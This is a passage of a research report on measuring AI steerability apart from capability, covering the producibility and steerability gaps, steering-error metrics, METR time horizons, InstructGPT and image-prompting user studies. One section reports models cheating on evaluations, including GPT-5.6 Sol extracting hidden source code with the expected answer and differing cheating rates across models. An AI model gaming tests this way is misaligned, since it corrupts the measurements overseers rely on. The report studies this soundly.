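# Steerability and capability as separate measures of AI progress

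## What steerability is, and why one capability score hides it

Steerability is how reliably an AI system does what a person specifies, across many specifications, when it is able to. Capability is what the system can do under favourable conditions, whether or not a given user can get it to do so. Most published measures of AI progress are designed to measure capability. Research on measuring steerability separately is newer, and there is much less of it.

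A language model can write excellent prose and still fail to produce the particular paragraph a user has in mind, even after she rewords her request. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news headlines. A model rewrote a headline in a certain style and tone, and a person who had seen the result got five attempts to prompt the same model into writing it again. Human raters were very satisfied with the outcome only 17% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the task was harder than everyday use because users could not put the target headline's words in their prompts. But the model had already written every target once, so a lack of ability does not explain the misses.

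The specification is the statement that the system receives. It may be a prompt, a goal state or a set of rules, and it often omits some of what people want, because they find it hard to put everything into words.

The definition of steerability includes "across many different specifications" because a model can do well on common requests and badly on unusual ones. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, give the example of rewriting a text to be "more formal and longer", which users often ask for, and "more formal but shorter", which they rarely do. A test built from real chat logs therefore contains many examples of the first request and few of the second. The condition "given that the system is able to" separates steerability from capability, since otherwise every inability would also count as a failure of steering. Vafa and colleagues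 point out that, with this condition, a model restricted to a single output would be perfectly steerable but almost useless. They therefore measure what a model cannot produce (the producibility gap) separately from what its users fail to reach (the steerability gap).

### The usual summaries of AI progress

The simplest summary of a model's capability is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model passes. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models pass nearly every task, so researchers have built scales that stay informative for longer.

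The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index to its expected score. The curve's position reflects how hard the benchmark is, and its steepness reflects how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch infers the difficulties from the overlapping results of many models, and it requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

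Epoch compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability useful for many tasks rather than particular skills. Epoch also warns that developers can inflate their models' scores by optimising for certain benchmarks, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field.

People now rely heavily on this number. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised the central finding in ECI terms, writing that Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

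METR's own scale, the "50%-task-completion time horizon", is based on how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Skilled people are first timed on each task, and AI systems then attempt the same tasks. A system's horizon is the time people need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the system works.

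The calculation is short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out METR's original model, in which p is the probability that a given AI completes a task that takes a person time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

METR fits α and β to each AI's record of successes and failures. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). A higher α means a longer horizon, and a higher β means success falls off faster as tasks get longer.

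In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best systems' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the strongest systems, and METR warned on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on work that a program can check but remained weaker on work that called for judgment.

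### What a failed item can mean

Suppose a benchmark item asks for a summary of an article in at most 100 words, and a model returns an accurate, readable 160-word summary. A strict scorer gives it zero, the same mark a model would get for failing to understand the article. A lenient scorer gives it full marks, so the score doesn't show that the model exceeded the limit. Either way, the score doesn't distinguish a model that couldn't do what was asked from one that could but did something else.

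The larger scales have the same problem. METR's calculation uses only whether each attempt succeeded, so a failure lowers the estimated horizon by the same amount whatever caused it. The ECI is fitted to whole benchmark scores, which don't include the causes of individual failures.

How much this can matter became clear when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in each of the ways it could treat those runs:

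| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Each row is a guess about what the model could have done honestly. Scoring the runs as failures assumes it couldn't do those tasks, and scoring them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, part of the difference between 11 hours and 270 hours comes from the wording.

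Models cheat at different rates, which can distort comparisons between them. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a rate of 62.8%, as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

A pass can also mislead. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than with an automatic check, so some of the work that passes the check falls short of what a person would want. METR also makes its tasks self-contained and carefully specified so that they are fair to both people and machines. That suits a test of capability, but it leaves out most of what a test of steerability should vary, because each task has one good specification and nobody asks the same system to do the same job in several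 different ways.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has found its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about why. The real tasks may be harder. They may also come with looser instructions, so that the models fill in the missing details wrongly. A success rate alone doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

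### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Developers encountered the difference between having a skill and applying it on request well before they could measure it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. That training gave it a wide range of skills, but continuing a web page is different from following an instruction. Users had to use those skills indirectly, often with a "few-shot" prompt that showed several worked examples before the real question.

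Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to some 13,000 prompts, then tuned GPT-3 on these responses. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs from the models. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in a further round of training. They called the result InstructGPT.

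The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt.

The drop from 85% to 71% shows that a better prompt recovered part of the difference, so part of what GPT-3 seemed to lack was already there for users who knew how to ask. Ouyang and colleagues similarly report that GPT-3 could answer questions about computer code, but only with more careful prompting. As tuning made the models easier to direct, their scores fell slightly on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the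 original next-word training back in.

The result is limited evidence about steerability, because raters' preferences also reflect other qualities. When asked to stick to a given text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), and raters presumably liked that too. The prompts also came mostly from people who were using earlier versions of InstructGPT, so their phrasing suited a model that follows instructions. Nor does raters' preference for the smaller model mean that it is more capable. The comparison does show that, in 2022, a modest amount of training aimed at people's requests increased their satisfaction with the answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

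Nearly all later models had this kind of training, and the concern changed. By 2024, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* assumed that models were powerful instruction followers, but argued that improving at this might still not make them steerable toward the full range of what users want.

### Consistency, alignment, safety and elicitation

Steerability overlaps with several more familiar ideas.

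Consistency is whether a system gives the same result when it runs the same task again. It differs from steerability, because a system can ignore a word limit every time and still be perfectly consistent. METR runs each task six times. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights how far it falls below the 50% horizon. That gap doesn't measure steerability, because both horizons come from the same tasks with the same instructions.

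In this report, alignment refers to whether a system's aims are good. A fully steerable system with no aims of its own would carry out a fraudster's specification as faithfully as anyone else's. Usage varies, and Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned when it acts on the user's intention. They include both the explicit intention, following instructions, and implicit ones such as staying truthful and harmless. Following instructions is close to steerability.

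Safety is about the harm that a system does or allows. It can conflict with steerability. When a model refuses to help with a phishing email, it fails to meet the user's specification, but its developers count the refusal as a success.

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. Before METR measures a new model, it tries different scaffolds (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) on a small set of practice tasks and fixes whatever causes spurious failures. Chang and colleagues do something similar for text when they generate many rewrites and keep the one closest to the request, which shows whether the model can produce a good one at all. Elicitation is part of measuring capability because it tries to find the best a model can do. Steerability is how close people get to that best performance with the requests they actually make. The two are hard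 to separate in practice because nobody can be sure that the elicitation was good enough, and a model that fails after a week of an expert's effort might have succeeded with a better prompt.

### Two open questions

Steerability may not be separate from capability, since following a specification could be just another skill. A model has to understand a request before it can satisfy it, and understanding improves as models get more capable, so ranking models by steerability might give nearly the same order as ranking them by capability. A second measure would then add little. Models with similar capability scores that differ widely in how well they do what people specify would be evidence that steerability is separate, provided the difference holds across many kinds of request.

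Another question is how steerability changes as capability grows. It could rise at the same rate, lag behind, or change independently of capability, depending on how developers train each model. InstructGPT shows that training can change a model's steerability without changing its size, but that is a single case from 2022, and people now want to direct systems that do days of work from a few lines of instruction.

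## Definitions that separate steering from capability

Researchers can test whether steerability is distinct from capability only if their measures of the two can diverge. The definitions in use fall roughly into two groups. Some measure how far an output falls short of what the user wanted, and others measure how far a prompt can move a model from its usual behaviour.

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

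The definition by Vafa and colleagues starts with one person who has one purpose, such as finding clip art for a scientific talk. A reward function, r, represents that purpose by giving every possible output a number for how well it would serve this person. The other symbols are:

- X is the set of all possible outputs, for example every possible image.
- m is the model, and S is its producible set, meaning the outputs in X that m can generate.
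- h(m, r) is the output that a person with reward function r ends up with after using m.
- r*(X) is the highest reward of any output in X, and r*(S) is the highest reward of any output in S.

The person's shortfall from the best possible reward then splits into two parts:

r*(X) − r(h(m, r)) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h(m, r))]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. The equation always holds because r*(S) cancels out. Neither gap can be negative, because S is a subset of X and always contains the user's output.

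Suppose the best possible illustration would be worth 10 to a user, the best one the model can generate is worth 8, and the one she gets is worth 5. The producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3. The developer then improves the model so that its best illustration is worth 9.5, but the user still gets one worth 5. The producibility gap falls to 0.5 and the steerability gap rises to 4.5. A benchmark that scored only the model's best images would record a large improvement, even though the user is no better off.

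The steerability gap rose from 3 to 4.5 even though the model hasn't become harder to use, because the gap is measured from the model's own best output. It grows whenever that output improves more than users' results do. Even if the user's illustration had improved from 5 to 6, the gap would have grown to 3.5. To know whether people are better off, one needs the reward they obtain as well as the gap.

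The gap also depends on who is using the model. Vafa and colleagues note that two people with the same reward function may steer differently, and they treat h as an average over users. An experienced user who got an illustration worth 7 from the original model would face a gap of 1 instead of 3. The interface and the number of attempts also affect h, so a steerability gap is strictly a property of a model together with its interface and its users.

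These quantities are usually impossible to calculate directly. The reward function is in somebody's head, and finding the best output in S would mean searching everything the model can generate. Showing people a target that the model has already generated, as Vafa and colleagues did with headlines, avoids both problems. If the target is x_g, the reward function becomes

r(x) = −d(x_g, x)

where d is how different people judge two outputs to be. The best possible reward is zero, and the model can achieve it because x_g is in S. The producibility gap disappears, and the steerability gap is simply d(x_g, h(m, r)), which raters can estimate by comparing the user's result with the target.

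### Distance from a target

Chang and colleagues describe each text with several measurable attributes, which show what went wrong in more detail than a single distance can. In their main test, the attributes are reading difficulty, formality, diversity of vocabulary and length, each measured with its own fixed formula. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Chang and colleagues rescaled every attribute so that the middle 95% of their 8,303 sample texts ran from 0 to 1. For reading difficulty, 0 corresponds to US school grade 2.8 and 1 to grade 12.9.

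Every text is then a point in what they call goal-space. The source text is at z₀, the user's target is at z*, and the model's rewrite is at ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between target and rewrite:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

A model's overall score is the average of this over many sources and targets. The error vector, z* − ẑ, also splits into a part along the direction of the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

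miscalibration = (size of the part along z* − z₀) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (size of the part at right angles to z* − z₀) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots the requested change, as a fraction of that change. Orthogonality measures side effects, as a fraction of the change the model actually makes. It equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

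Suppose a source text is scored on just two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and starts at (0.2, 0.2). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the target is (0.6, 0.2), a rise of about four school grades in reading difficulty. The model returns a text at (0.5, 0.5).

- The error vector is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32.
- The rewrite is 0.1 short on reading difficulty, out of a requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25.
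- Formality rose by 0.3, and the text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 in total, so orthogonality is about 0.71.

Other rewrites of the same text show how the three numbers behave:

| Rewrite | What the model did | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Most of the requested change, plus a large side effect | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (0.28, 0.2) | A fifth of the requested change, no side effect | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0 |
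| (0.2, 0.21) | Almost nothing, and in the wrong attribute | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | Returned the source unchanged | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

The top two rewrites have the same steering error for different reasons, which is why the error is worth splitting into components. The bottom two show how the orthogonality score can mislead. A negligible side effect gets the worst possible score if the model changed nothing else, while an unchanged copy gets the best (the formula gives zero divided by zero for the copy, which I count as zero in the table).

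Chang and colleagues note that a model can trivially minimise orthogonality, their measure of side effects, by copying the input text. One small model they tested did this on 13% of prompts. Side-effect scores therefore mean little unless the steering error is reported with them.

People also don't make requests in exact numbers, such as a formality of 0.35. Chang and colleagues generate each request from a template that uses "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and neither word for changes in between. When they report scores, they sort targets and rewrites into the same bands, so that a model isn't penalized for missing an exact number that the prompt didn't include.

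The steering error includes both gaps that Vafa and colleagues separate, which are the model's inability to produce the target and the failure to steer it to a target it can produce. Chang and colleagues choose targets that a rewrite should be able to reach, but a particular model may not be able to reach them, so a large error could come from either gap.

### Movement from a baseline

Some kinds of behaviour have no obvious target. It's hard to say, for example, exactly how agreeable a model should be when someone asks it to be agreeable. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how far prompting shifts a model from its baseline, which is its behaviour when nobody steers it.

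They start with a list of statements that express a trait or its opposite. Some of the statements go into the model's standing instructions as principles to live by. The researchers then ask the model, yes or no, whether it would say other statements about the same trait. From many such answers they estimate a profile, which is a probability distribution for how likely the model is to display the trait. The steerability index for pushing a trait upwards is

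γ⁺ = [W(base, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(top, bottom)

"Base" is the model's profile without the principles, and "steered" is its profile with them. "Top" is the profile of a model that always answers in favour of the trait, and "bottom" is that of a model that always answers against it. W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how far it moves. The downward index, γ⁻, has "bottom" in place of "top" in the numerator and uses principles that oppose the trait. Both indices run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the prompt moved the model in the opposite direction to the one intended.

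If each profile were a single number between 0 and 1, W would be the difference between two profiles. Suppose a model scores 0.7 for agreeableness at baseline, 0.9 with agreeable principles and 0.4 with disagreeable ones. The upward index is (0.3 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.2, and the downward index is (0.7 − 0.4) / 1 = 0.3.

Miehling and colleagues define steering capacity as the distance from the baseline to the extreme. In this example, the upward capacity is 0.3. The formula divides by the full range instead of by this capacity, so the upward index cannot exceed 0.3. A model with a baseline of 0.95 could score at most 0.05. A low index can therefore mean that a model is hard to steer or that it already behaves as asked, and only the baseline shows which.

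Other measures of movement use different controls. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) covers a method that adds a vector to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The paper defines steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's preference for the desired answer against the vector's strength. Ordinary users can't add such a vector. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures how strongly short phrases at the end of a prompt shift a model's outputs, and describes the result as relative to a fixed prompting and scoring procedure.

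None of these measures penalises a model for going further than the user asked. A user who wants a slightly warmer reply may be worse off with a model with a high index, because a small hint makes it gush.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction in *GENCTRL* using control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with directing systems such as aircraft. An output is reachable if some sequence of user inputs leads to it from a given starting prompt. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt. It is calibrated if its output matches the request. A model that always writes 11 − n words when asked for n, with n between 1 and 10, can reach every length in that range but is not calibrated. A user who had worked out the rule could get any of those lengths, but everyone else would get the wrong length every time.

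### Holding capability fixed

To blame a failure on steering, researchers need evidence that the model could have succeeded. They have three main ways of getting it.

Taking the target from the model's own outputs gives the most direct evidence that the model can produce it, since it has already done so. For images, though, the output depends on a random seed as well as the prompt, and users in the main study by Vafa and colleagues didn't know the target's seed. Letting users choose seeds made no significant difference.

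The method's scores still depend on both the model's responsiveness and the user's skill at describing what she sees. The method also gives each model its own set of targets. A model with a narrow, predictable style may give its users easier targets than a more varied model, so a difference in scores could come partly from a difference in targets. And the method doesn't account for goals that people have but the model can't meet.

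*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes only tasks that a strong model has solved. The benchmark tests whether models can follow instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A strong "generator" model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, gets up to eight attempts at each task, and the task stays in the benchmark if at least one attempt satisfies every constraint.

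This shows that the generator can solve the task, but not that the model under test can. A much smaller model may fail simply because it lacks the ability. Even for the generator, the evidence is fairly weak. A generator that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of at least one success in eight, so many tasks that it usually fails can still pass.

The filter also changes the mix of tasks. Among the tasks with program-checked constraints that passed the filter, a few types of constraint dominated and most tasks had only one constraint, so Xu and colleagues had to discard some tasks to rebalance the set. Rebalancing evens out the categories, but the hardest tasks within each category are still likely to be missing.

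In one case, the model being tested also generated the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 generated all the tasks in the part of the benchmark that covers qualities such as tone and audience, and had solved each at least once. When Xu and colleagues tested it on these tasks, it passed 76.5%. A complete lack of ability can't explain most of the failures, although some may reflect disagreement among the AI judges that graded the answers.

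Researchers compare a model's single answer with its best of N, which they find by scoring N answers to the same prompt. In a simplified two-attribute test by Chang and colleagues, the average steering error of the small model Llama 3.1 8B was 0.30 for one answer and 0.21 for the best of 128. About 0.09 of the error therefore came from failing to deliver an answer that the model could produce. The cause of the other 0.21 is unclear, because more attempts or a different prompt might have produced better answers.

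How many attempts are enough depends on how rare a good answer is. If each attempt has probability p of producing one, the chance that N attempts all miss is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1%, even 128 attempts would miss 28% of the time. Cheng and colleagues turn this reasoning into a minimum sample size. Suppose that outputs fall into K bands, such as ten levels of formality, and that a researcher wants to be sure, with confidence 1 − δ, of seeing every band that has at least probability p. The number of samples has to be at least K and at least

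log(δ/K) / log(1 − p)

For ten bands, a p of 5% and 95% confidence, the researcher needs 104 samples. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of input the researcher sampled, so an unusual prompt might still reach a band that never appeared in the samples.

The cutoff p also keeps the producible set from including nearly everything. A language model that picks each word at random from its predictions gives almost any text some tiny probability, so without a cutoff the producibility gap would nearly disappear.

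A large N has the opposite problem of crediting the model for luck. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 90% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this with two thresholds on a model's probability of success. A task is effectively impossible for the model below the lower threshold and reliably solvable above the upper one. Best-of-N results are hardest to interpret for tasks in between.

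Best-of-N also mixes steerability with consistency. A model whose answers vary a lot from run to run tends to gain more from extra attempts than a steadier one, even if both interpret the request equally well. Someone also has to pick the best answer. Chang and colleagues can do this with formulas because they know the target's coordinates, but a user would have to read all 128 rewrites.

### Objections to the definitions

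The most basic objection is that following an instruction is just another skill. Miehling and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that more sophisticated models tended to be more steerable. They also relate prompt steerability to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which improves with model size. Some definitions of capability even include part of steerability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability only if it performs well on average over a range of prompts and small changes of wording don't matter.

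Even if following instructions is a skill, it is worth measuring separately, because a failure to follow them can spoil the results of any other skill and can have a different remedy from a lack of ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. The remedy may not involve changing the model. Vafa and colleagues found that users of one image model improved their pictures more than twice as much when they chose between suggested variations as when they reworded their prompts. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference didn't come from better training.

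Whether a separate measure of steerability adds anything in practice is an empirical question. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* likewise treats the opposite worry, that more capable systems will be harder to steer, as a hypothesis to test.

Another objection is that a useless model with only one output gets a perfect steerability gap of zero. Vafa and colleagues respond by reporting the producibility gap as well. They compare the two gaps to the two kinds of error in a statistical test, where it is easy to eliminate false alarms by never raising an alarm. They also tested a milder version of the problem by limiting an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to one, two or three random seeds instead of the usual four billion or so. They estimated producibility by checking how closely each version could match images from unrelated models. With fewer seeds,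 users got closer to their targets, but the model got worse at matching the outside images.

The objection doesn't apply to every definition. A model with one output never moves from its baseline, so its index under Miehling and colleagues' formula is zero. It would also have a large average steering error in goal-space, because most targets would be far from the one text it can write. The steerability gap is vulnerable to the objection because it leaves out everything the model can't do, which is also why it is useful.

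The last objection is that the result depends on which goals the researchers sample. Suppose model A has a steering error of 0.2 on common requests and 0.6 on rare ones, while model B has an error of 0.3 on both. If 90% of the test requests are common, as they might be in real use, A's average error is 0.24, which is lower than B's. If only half are common, A's average error rises to 0.40, which is higher than B's.

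Both averages are legitimate, but they measure different things. Sampling requests as they occur in real use estimates how satisfied today's users are likely to be. Spreading them evenly tests whether the model can be steered anywhere within the range, including where few people have tried. Chang and colleagues prefer an even spread, but their results barely changed when they sampled the source texts as they came. That is only partly reassuring, because they still drew the requested changes at random, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with the mix of requests that people actually make.

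An even spread isn't neutral either, because it depends on the scale. Chang and colleagues' scale for length runs from 78 to 1,509 words, so half the texts in an even spread would be longer than about 790 words. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of length counts equally, the halfway point would be about 340 words. Neither scale is wrong, but a model that does poorly on long texts would look more steerable on the logarithmic one.

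## User studies: people steering a model toward a known target

Vafa and colleagues measured the steerability gap mainly with images, using targets that each model had already generated. They tested ten text-to-image models, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, four Stable Diffusion models and two versions of Flux.

To make each goal image, the researchers gave a model a caption from a public dataset of detailed image descriptions. Participants saw the goal image but not the caption. They wrote a prompt, looked at what the same model returned and revised the prompt, making five attempts per goal image. The study had 277 participants and 554 goal images, for a total of 2,770 attempts. Separate raters made 18,550 judgments of the results.

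### How close people got

Raters said how satisfied they would be if they had wanted the goal image and received the participant's image. They would have been unsatisfied 60% of the time. They chose "very unsatisfied" for 27% of the images and "very satisfied" for only 10%. Trying again helped a little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

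Photon Flash, from Luma Labs, got the highest similarity ratings and DALL-E 2 the lowest. Larger models did only marginally better than smaller ones from the same family. On DreamSim, an automatic score that estimates how alike two images look to people, the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 both averaged 0.67. But DALL-E 3 scored 0.62, compared with 0.52 for DALL-E 2. These comparisons are rough, because each model's targets came from its own outputs.

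Reproducing a particular picture is also a hard test. An image contains far more detail than anyone would put in a prompt, and the same prompt gives a different picture each time because the model starts from a new random seed. Vafa and colleagues don't report how close to the target the original caption would have come with a new seed, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall a perfect prompter could have avoided.

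A test with restricted seeds suggests that randomness accounts for some of the mismatch between users' attempts and the goal image. With a single seed, every attempt used the same seed as the goal image, so only the wording of the prompt could cause a mismatch. Steerability rose, but producibility fell.

A generated image could also miss the goal because the user described the goal poorly. To check this, raters read each prompt and chose whether it better described the goal image or the generated image. If the model had followed the prompt, the prompt should have described the generated image at least as well as the goal image. Raters chose the goal image for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts.

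The 54% rate is weak evidence against the models, because a description like "a dog on a beach" might fit both pictures equally well and leave raters to guess. The rise to 62% is stronger evidence, because it suggests that people's descriptions of the goal improved more over the five attempts than the images did. However, the rate for DALL-E 3 fell slightly, from 56% to 52%, and the margins of error for single models are wide.

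### Improvement that needs no steering

On average, a participant's best image scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first. But outputs vary, so the best of five attempts would usually beat the first even if the participant had learned nothing.

Vafa and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from those extra chances. They gave GPT-4o only the first prompt from each of 100 of the participants' sessions and asked it to write four variations with more detail, without showing it the goal image or any generated images. The best of the four achieved 52% of the improvement that people had made in their four remaining attempts. With 20 variations, the best achieved 87%.

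About half of the 23% required no information about the target, but without this control readers would naturally credit all of it to people learning how to steer. If users can get most of their improvement by generating more pictures and keeping the best one, their ability to direct the model adds fairly little.

The control doesn't measure luck alone, because GPT-4o had to add detail and more detailed prompts may work better in general. The remaining 48% also doesn't all come from learning how the model responds. People could see the goal throughout, so someone who had forgotten to mention a red roof, for example, could notice and improve the prompt without learning anything about the model.

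### Headlines

The text study avoids the problem of describing a picture, since a headline already consists of words. It was much smaller, with 62 participants steering five language models toward 118 goal headlines, and 70 other people giving 2,030 ratings. Raters were very satisfied only 17% of the time, and they judged the final headline closer to the goal than the first in 47% of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

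In one case the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant, who couldn't quote it, asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's first answer had an academic tone and the phrase "Artistic Evolution". The participant then kept adding instructions to the end of the prompt. The fifth answer, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", had lost both the tone and the phrase.

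All five models did about equally badly, with average satisfaction between 2.48 and 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.48 and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 2.59, so there is no sign that the newer model was easier to steer. With only about 24 headlines per model, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Adapting to a better model

When people get a more capable model, they may also write different prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the new model's benefit depends on that change.

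Researchers asked 1,893 people to copy one of 15 pictures, mostly from stock-image sites. Each person was randomly given either DALL-E 2 or a version of DALL-E 3, wrote at least ten prompts, and could earn a bonus worth twice their basic pay. Because the pictures didn't come from the models, a miss could reflect the model's lack of ability as well as poor steering. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which removed much of the luck that complicates the study by Vafa and colleagues.

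Afterwards they ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. If Q(model, prompts) is the average quality that a model achieves with a set of prompts, the total gain splits into two parts:

gain = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

The first bracket is what people gain from the better model if they keep their prompts the same. The second is the extra gain from the prompts they write after using it. The total gain was 0.0164 on the similarity scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The model alone contributed 0.0084 (51%) and the new prompts 0.0079 (48%). The percentages don't add up to exactly 100 because they come from separate estimates. The estimate for the prompts is much less precise than the one for the model.

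People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those written by people using DALL-E 2. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was about the same, so the extra words were probably not padding. The longer prompts did not produce significantly better results on DALL-E 2 than the original DALL-E 2 prompts, so the added detail was useful only with a model that could act on it. In this case, capability and steerability seem to have improved together, and users needed to change their behaviour to get the full benefit.

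The published version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), adds an experiment in which another 1,857 people used the same models to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer. This time their new prompts accounted for only 7% of the gain, which was not significantly different from zero, and the model accounted for the other 93%.

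A likely explanation is that many different logos can satisfy a brief, so precise control matters less than it does when there is only one right answer. The measurement may also have missed some of the value of control. A language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the logos in pairs and picked the one that better met the brief, but it had no information about the logo each participant had in mind. Human raters would have lacked that information too, and those the researchers tried disagreed too often to provide a stable ranking.

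Both experiments covered a single upgrade between models that are now old, and the models had no memory of earlier prompts. Users of current chat systems can usually ask for changes to a previous result, so they may adapt differently.

Another group in each experiment used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites every prompt to improve the resulting image. Participants didn't know about the rewriting. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), apparently because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target or changed what the user meant. In the logo task, it made no significant difference.

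### Changing the interface

Hidden rewriting made steering harder, but other changes around an image model can make it easier. Vafa and colleagues compared rewording prompts with choosing suggested variations in a trial of 500 people. Everyone began by writing a prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small open model that the researchers could modify. Some participants then rewrote their prompts as before, while others saw two variations of their current image in each round and either chose one or kept the current one.

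The system made the variations by mixing random noise into the numbers from which the model builds an image. In another version, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to find how large the changes should be in each round. They ran 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program always chose the image closest to the goal. The finished system had no access to the goal.

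Some goals came from ordinary captions and others were abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table gives the change in DreamSim score between the first and last image, and how often the last image was closer to the goal:

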